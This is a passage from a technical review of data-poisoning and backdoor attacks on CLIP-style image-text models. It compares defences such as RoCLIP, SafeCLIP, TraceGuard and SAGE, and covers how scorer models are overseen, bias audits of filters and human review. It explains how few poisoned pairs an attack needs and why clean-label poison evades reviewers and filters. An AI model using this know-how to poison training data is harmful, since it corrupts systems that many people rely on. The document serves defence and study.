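| MM-Poison | 20.8 / −59.0 | 19.8 / −74.5 | −24.6 / +0.3 | 15.2 / −8.9 |
| BadCLIP | 0 / +25.5 | 0.1 / −2.6 | 19.0 / −23.5 | 10.3 / −12.1 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.9 / −17.8 | 4.6 / −55.4 | −1.4 / −6.8 | 0.2 / +11.4 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85.4 / −5.2 | 64.4 / −25.2 | 27.0 / −23.6 | 4.0 / −1.4 |

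RoCLIP did best overall, though no defence in the table worked against every attack. It nearly eliminated ToxicTextCLIP, which TraceGuard failed to stop, and worked almost as well against BadCLIP++. CleanCLIP did little in these five tests but cut another attack, C², by 92 points with no loss of ordinary performance.

A fall in attack success is weak evidence for a defense if the model no longer works. RoCLIP lowered MM-Poison's success by 20.8 points and ordinary performance by 59. MM-Poison succeeds when the attacker's class appears among the top five results, and a model that can no longer match images with text will rarely return that class either. TraceGuard lowered MM-Poison's success by 19.8 points and ordinary performance by only 0.5.

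SafeCLIP probably did poorly partly because the datasets were small. Four of these five tests used about 100,000 pairs. According to SafeCLIP's developers, its first safe set holds 18% of a three-million-pair dataset but only 6% of a 100,000-pair one. Ordinary training in those four tests would therefore have started with about 6,000 pairs. Li and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, although they reported TraceGuard's failures too.

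The developers' results don't agree with each other either. In attacks on single photographs from Conceptual Captions, the success rate against RoCLIP was 12.5% in the developers' first paper and 0% in their second. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.25%, and Li and colleagues found no effect. Zhang and colleagues used more poison than the developers did in those two tests, but that can't fully explain the higher rate, because the developers reported 12.5% even with 1% of the data poisoned.

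### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give every defence the same dataset, the same poisoned pairs and the same amount of training, but the existing comparisons don't. Zhang and colleagues' million-pair accuracy comparison has the same figures for RoCLIP as RoCLIP's first paper, and the same ImageNet and CIFAR figures for SafeCLIP as SafeCLIP's. These figures therefore seem to come from the earlier experiments, which used less poison. Training length also differed, from 24 passes for RoCLIP to 32 for OTCCLIP and 48 for SafeCLIP. This affects security as well as accuracy, because longer training makes attacks more likely to succeed, which is why RoCLIP's developers stopped at 24.

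The undefended model should also get any ordinary improvement that a defence includes. RoCLIP's altered images and captions would have made the undefended model more accurate and much harder to poison, so comparing RoCLIP with a model trained without them overstates the benefit of the pool. Warm-up passes and the search for new captions should count towards the training budget.

Researchers should then compare the defences at equal clean accuracy. Most defences have a setting that trades accuracy for security, such as how often RoCLIP uses its pool or how fast SafeCLIP enlarges its safe set. Researchers could adjust each setting until accuracy falls by, say, 5% of the undefended model's accuracy, and then measure how often the attacks succeed. A relative limit is better than a fixed number of points because the undefended models' accuracy differs so much between tests. SafeCLIP lost 76.8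 points in Li and colleagues' test, so the undefended model must have scored at least 76.8%, while the models trained on three million pairs in SafeCLIP's own paper averaged under 20%.

The tests also need more targets. SafeCLIP was tested against attacks on 16 photographs, and no successes in 16 attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 17%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would require about 300 photographs with no successes. The datasets should be larger too, because no experiment that trained a defended model from scratch used more than about three million pairs.

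Finally, researchers should report accuracy on rare subjects separately. RoCLIP and OTCCLIP can replace an unusual caption with a more common one, and SafeCLIP may hold back an unusual pair for most of training. An average over common classes could hide any resulting loss of accuracy on rare subjects.

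## Who checks the model that checks the data?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that is too large for people to inspect. Training data is a simple case. Nobody can read three million captions, let alone several billion, so builders use a model to score the text-image pairs, and that model needs checking too. Researchers usually train a new model on the pairs it keeps and measure the new model's accuracy. This is a good test of whether the filter helps on average, but it doesn't show which good pairs the filter removes or whether an attack gets through.

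### How much a person would have to read

Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single photograph sometimes worked with three poisoned pairs among 3 million. Suppose a reviewer reads a random share $f$ of the dataset and recognises every poisoned pair in it. Each poisoned pair has a probability of about $1-f$ of being in the unread part, so the reviewer misses all three with probability $(1-f)^3$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one,

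$$(1-f)^3 = 0.05, \qquad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} = 1 - 0.368 = 0.632$$

which is 1.9 million pairs. At ten seconds each, that takes about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. A 95% chance of finding all three would mean reading 98% of the dataset.

A backdoor that uses 300 pairs is easier to find. Reading about 30,000 pairs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them, and one person could do that in two or three weeks. But the other 299 would still be in the dataset, and a reviewer who finds one picture of a dog with a caption about basketball will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

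Reading more of the data hardly helps to catch clean-label poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected 16 attacks on image classifiers and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels. If a reviewer of captioned images did equally badly, reading all 3 million pairs would give only a 36% chance of noticing at least one of the three poisoned pairs ($1 - 0.86^3$).

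Sampling works much better for common faults than for rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 pairs gives the share of mismatches to within about three percentage points, whatever the size of the dataset. People can therefore check a scorer's average performance with little work, but they can't rule out a rare attack this way.

### The scorer's own training data

A scorer also learns from captioned images, and it seems more sensitive to bad pairs than an ordinary model. Fang and colleagues trained several scorers on 10 million pairs each. The first learned only from CC12M, a fairly clean public dataset. For the others, they replaced a growing share of CC12M with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. They then used each scorer to filter DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and trained a new model on each filtered set.

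The scorers' accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as the share of unfiltered data in their training sets grew. But their performance as filters dropped as soon as even a small part of that data was unfiltered, and the datasets they produced were then only slightly better than the unfiltered pool.

This seems to conflict with Pareek and colleagues' theory, in which random mismatches leave a scorer's ranking of pairs unchanged. But the theory assumes that the scorer has enough data to average out the mismatches, and 10 million pairs may be too few. Besides differing in clean fraction, unfiltered web data contains more repeated errors, advertising and foreign-language captions than CC12M. Fang and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a scorer needs good data, but not how much of the damage comes from mismatches. It also used ordinary web pairs, so it doesn't show how a scorer would respond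 to an attacker's pairs.

### A model that filters its own data

Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested whether a scorer that starts with poor data can improve without outside help. They trained a model on all the available pairs in DataComp's smallest pool, used it to select the top 30%, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated the process. Each model's average score on 38 tasks was:

| Model | Pairs it trained on | Average score |
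|---|---|---|
| First | All pairs | 13.5% |
| Second | Top 30% chosen by the first model | 14.6% |
| Third | Top 30% chosen by the second | 15.4% |
| Fourth | Top 30% chosen by the third | 15.6% |
| For comparison | Top 30% chosen by OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8% |

The small first gain fits Fang and colleagues' finding, but by the fourth model the home-made scorer was nearly as good as OpenAI's. The procedure still wasted computing power, since a single model trained on all the pairs for as long as the four models together reached 18.4%.

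The circularity is a problem because a model can learn an error and then choose more data that agrees with it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare this with self-training, in which a model labels its own training examples and may grow confident in wrong labels. Their main method therefore keeps every pair and doubles the top 30%.

That safeguard protects unusual clean pairs, but it could make an attack worse. *Better Safe than Sorry* found that poisoned pairs can score as well as clean ones early in training. If all the poisoned pairs reached the top 30%, doubling that 30% would make the poisoned share of the training data about 1.5 times as large (2/1.3). Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested their method on ordinary web data, so how often this would happen is unknown.

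### Dependence on a few public encoders

Most builders avoid this loop by using someone else's scorer, very often OpenAI's CLIP. Fang and colleagues note that most large public image-text datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp-1B, depend on it. Other groups have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION's data, so a builder who switches to one of these still relies indirectly on OpenAI's model. Even Fang and colleagues' best scorer started from OpenAI's weights.

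A flaw in CLIP could affect many datasets, and outsiders can't inspect its training data because OpenAI has not released it. Hong and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation lists any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope. They argue that this excludes using it to filter data for commercial products.

One suspected flaw is that the filter misjudges recent subjects. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's CLIP has trouble with topics newer than its training data, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. Hong and colleagues found that pairs from newer web addresses were slightly more likely to pass the filter, though they could date only 22.7% of their sample. Both findings can be true because most pictures on new pages show familiar things, and together they suggest that any loss is limited to new subjects.

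Builders can filter data without OpenAI's model. In DataComp's pool of 1.28 billion pairs, Fang and colleagues' scorer that learned only from public datasets did slightly better than OpenAI's. The resulting models reached 59.1% on ImageNet with their scorer and 57.8% with OpenAI's. Starting their best type of scorer from random weights instead of OpenAI's lowered the average score in that pool only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.548. Builders therefore seem to depend on OpenAI's model more out of habit than technical necessity.

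### An audit of CLIP filtering

Hong and colleagues compared how often the standard top-30% filter keeps pairs from DataComp's smallest pool across different kinds of captions, images and websites.

| Kind of pair | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions with the word "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| One face, which a CLIP-based method classed as male | 28% |
| One face, which the same method classed as female | 25% |
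| Sites that a web service listed as pornographic, violent or extremist | 25% |

Pass rates varied widely by language. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed 48% of the time, which implies that they make up about 57% of what the filter keeps. Captions in other languages would then pass only about 20% of the time on average, with Western languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French doing best. Many of the rejected non-English captions may be accurate, since a scorer trained mostly on English can't score them reliably.

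Hong and colleagues extend this conclusion to the non-English part of LAION-5B, but that is doubtful because LAION scored those pairs with a multilingual version of CLIP, which could have quite different biases.

Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. When the auditors looked only at English captions, the gap shrank and some non-Western regions had high pass rates, so language explains part of the gap.

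Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed much less often than other captions that mention people's identities. Captions with "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also had a word for men than if they had a word for women, while the opposite was true for "queen" and "valentines".

For images, the auditors used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate gender and age in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The male group had 42.1% more pictures than the female group before filtering and 63.9% more after. Below age 20, the female groups were larger and passed the filter more often, while the reverse was true above 20.

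Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this effect, in which groups that are already rare in the data become rarer after filtering. Their results on race fit this pattern less well. Images that the CLIP-based method classed as white made up 66.8% of the sample but passed the filter less often than those it classed as Latino or Black, and images it classed as Asian passed least often. The filter changes the mix of people in the data, but it doesn't always favour the largest group.

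The audit also compared websites and found that stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. *The New York Times* and other large American and British news sites also had high pass rates, as did Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets. These sites tend to describe their pictures carefully, so the filter was probably working as intended. But their owners often sell or license this material, and Hong and colleagues warn that the filter concentrates it in the training data.

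The filter was a poor substitute for content moderation, which is unsurprising because an offensive caption can describe its image accurately. It kept 1,038 of 4,104 pairs from the sites in the last row of the table, only slightly below the usual rate. By extrapolation, about 33 million such pairs would pass in the largest pool.

The audit's main limitation is that it measures what the filter removed, but not whether those removals were correct. Some groups may appear more often on sites with bad alt text, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The software that guessed people's gender and race also makes mistakes. In a useful follow-up, people who read the relevant languages would rate how well the text and image match in a few hundred pairs from each group. If pass rates still differed between groups for pairs with equal human ratings, the scorer would be at fault.

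### Suspicious scores without an attack

Filters that look for poison also remove clean data unevenly. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard, the filter that compares each pair with its neighbours in several ways, on datasets with no added poison:

| Dataset | Share removed on its own | Share removed within a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| MSCOCO, training images | 10.0% | 7.1% |
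| MSCOCO, validation images | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR (pictures with instructions for changing them) | Not reported | 25.8% |

The mixture contained equal numbers of pairs from each source, and TraceGuard removed 20% of it. TraceGuard was eight times as likely to remove pairs from Conceptual Captions when the dataset also contained the other three sources. A high suspicion score may therefore mean only that a pair comes from a different kind of source than its neighbours.

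Part of the problem is TraceGuard's design. If no group of pairs stands out clearly enough, it uses the smallest candidate cut, so its first selection is never empty. A later step can replace that selection with a better one, but the method cannot reliably identify a clean dataset.

Removing clean pairs might even help an attacker. When Li and colleagues removed randomly chosen clean pairs from the dataset for ToxicTextCLIP, a text-based attack, the attack success rate rose from 81% to 94%. They trained only one model for each condition, so the increase could be chance, but it could also be because fewer clean pairs were left to counteract the poisoned ones.

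TraceGuard's results also depend heavily on which public model supplies the embeddings. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 of their attacks with four other encoders without changing the settings. The last two columns show their results averaged for each encoder.

| Encoder | Recall, patch backdoor | Recall, BadCLIP++ | Recall, MP-Nav | Average recall | Average clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
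| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 100% | 1% | 0% | 72.4% | 6.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 62% | 100% | 63.3% | 12.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 12% | 10% | 0% | 28.1% | 9.1% |

The 98.4% recall therefore applies to only one encoder, and the fixed settings seem to suit that encoder unusually well. The first three models in the table all come from OpenAI, yet they give completely different results on some attacks. The poisoned pairs were the same each time, so a pair's suspicion score depends on the encoder as well as the pair.

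A builder might want to block a website after a filter flags many of its text-image pairs, but the site could just have an unusual style or subject. Li and colleagues warn against treating a pair's removal as proof of malicious intent.

### Using scorers that learned from different data

A second scorer can catch mistakes specific to the first. In Li and colleagues' test, CLIP ViT-B/16 missed the MP-Nav attack entirely, and adding OpenCLIP would have caught it. But OpenCLIP also removed 53% of the clean pairs in that case. In another attack, MM-Poison, all four alternative encoders missed over 90% of the poison, so adding more scorers doesn't guarantee that any of them will detect it.

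The scorers also need to be independent. Two models that learned from the same English-language web pages are likely to make similar mistakes, even if different organisations trained them. Fang and colleagues found that combining several scorers raised costs without improving the trained models, so a builder would have to justify the expense on security grounds. A cheaper way to use a second scorer is to have a person review the pairs on which the two disagree.

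### Small sets of verified examples

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts from a few examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. For their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, they used 22 examples: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. That is far too few to train a detector on, so SAGE compares each remaining image with all 22, using an encoder trained on a separate dataset. With $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ to verified example $j$, and $g_j$ equal to 1 for poison and 0 for clean, the score is

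$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here τ sets how strongly the closest examples dominate. It multiplies the similarity, whereas CLIP's temperature divides it. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5.

In a made-up example with τ = 10, an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons, 0.7 to the two clean examples of its own class and 0.3 to the other 18. Its score is 0.86, so SAGE removes it. A second image has a similarity of 0.7 to both poisons, 0.8 to the two clean examples of its class and 0.3 to the other 18. Its score is 0.26, so SAGE keeps it.

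Each CIFAR-10 dataset contained 500 clean-label poisons meant to make a classifier mislabel one picture. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed no more than 2% of the data. Attacks that had succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials then succeeded in at most 5%. SAGE was less effective against four backdoors, whose success rates fell from about 90% to between 13% and 46%. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only half of the poison but cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

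This is strong evidence that confirmed poison is valuable, but the method has several limits for captioned web data:

- Han and colleagues tested image classifiers, with poison making up 1% of CIFAR-10. Web-scale attacks can use a hundredth of that rate.
- The verified clean examples have to cover every class. With randomly chosen ones, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200, and a web crawl has no list of classes to sample from.
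- The two confirmed poisons came from the attack that SAGE then had to find. They may be of little use against a different attack in the same dataset.
- An attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this might weaken the attack.

The verified examples also have to be correct. Han and colleagues cite tests in which older defences that rely on a supposedly clean reference set failed when under 1% of that set was poisoned. One failed with a single poisoned image among 100. SAGE needs fewer verified examples, so experts can check each one more carefully, but Han and colleagues did not test what happens if the experts make a mistake.

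A reference set like this looks most useful after an incident, when investigators have found part of an attack and need to find the rest.

### Records of origin

Official advice on data integrity relies mainly on tracking where data came from. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, warns about datasets collected from the web: "one cannot simply assume that these datasets are clean". It advises builders to check a dataset as far as possible before using it, sign it digitally when it arrives, and record every later change in a log that nobody can secretly alter.

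These measures catch tampering after collection, including the expired-domain attack that content hashes also stop. They can also help a builder clean up, because once someone finds a poisoned pair, a record of origin leads to everything else from the same source. Another use appears in Hong and colleagues' audit, which used a list of website categories to identify the roughly 1% of pairs that came from pornographic, violent or extremist sites, without opening any images.

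A record of origin can't show that a caption was true when its author published it. The agencies acknowledge this limit of content credentials, which are signed metadata attached to a picture that records who made or edited it. An attacker can publish false captions on a website under a real name, and the record of who published them will still be accurate.

The guidance also advises builders to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Such a certificate wouldn't cover undiscovered attacks. The guidance's advice to use only authoritative sources where possible is hard to follow with a web crawl, which is useful mainly because it draws on so many sources.

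### Human review of flagged pairs

A filter can make human review practical by narrowing the search. Suppose a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 300 poisoned ones, and TraceGuard performs at its average rates. It would flag about 295 of the poisoned pairs and 162,000 clean ones. A reviewer would then need to read about 1,600 flagged pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned pair, compared with 30,000 pairs from the whole dataset. If the dataset contained only three poisoned pairs and TraceGuard flagged them all, the reviewer would need to read about 100,000 flagged pairs, compared with 1.9 million from the whole dataset.

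Reading about 2,600 flagged pairs would give the same chance of seeing two of the 300 poisoned pairs, the number SAGE needed in its main tests. Review and a verified set could therefore work well together if people can see the poison. Reviewers would need forensic tools to detect clean-label poison, and they would still not see any attack that the filter had missed.

Reviewers should also read random samples of both the kept and the removed pairs, separately for each language and type of source. A few hundred pairs per group would show whether the filter is discarding accurate captions, which reviewers can't learn from reading only the flagged pairs.

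### Tests after training

Testing the finished model measures the harm directly, no matter how the poison got in. Such a test would have exposed ToxicTextCLIP, for example, which survived despite TraceGuard's high recall.

A builder can test an image generator by requesting pictures of thousands of everyday things and checking whether the pictures show them. This should catch an attack that makes the model draw cats for "dog". But researchers often use a CLIP model to do this check, as Shan and colleagues did alongside human raters. If that model comes from the same family as the scorer that filtered the data, both may miss the same fault, so people should check some of the pictures.

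Hidden triggers are much harder to test for. One option is Huang and colleagues' search for patterns that force a particular caption, though it can raise false alarms. An attack on a single photograph is even harder to detect, because only the attacker knows which photograph to test.
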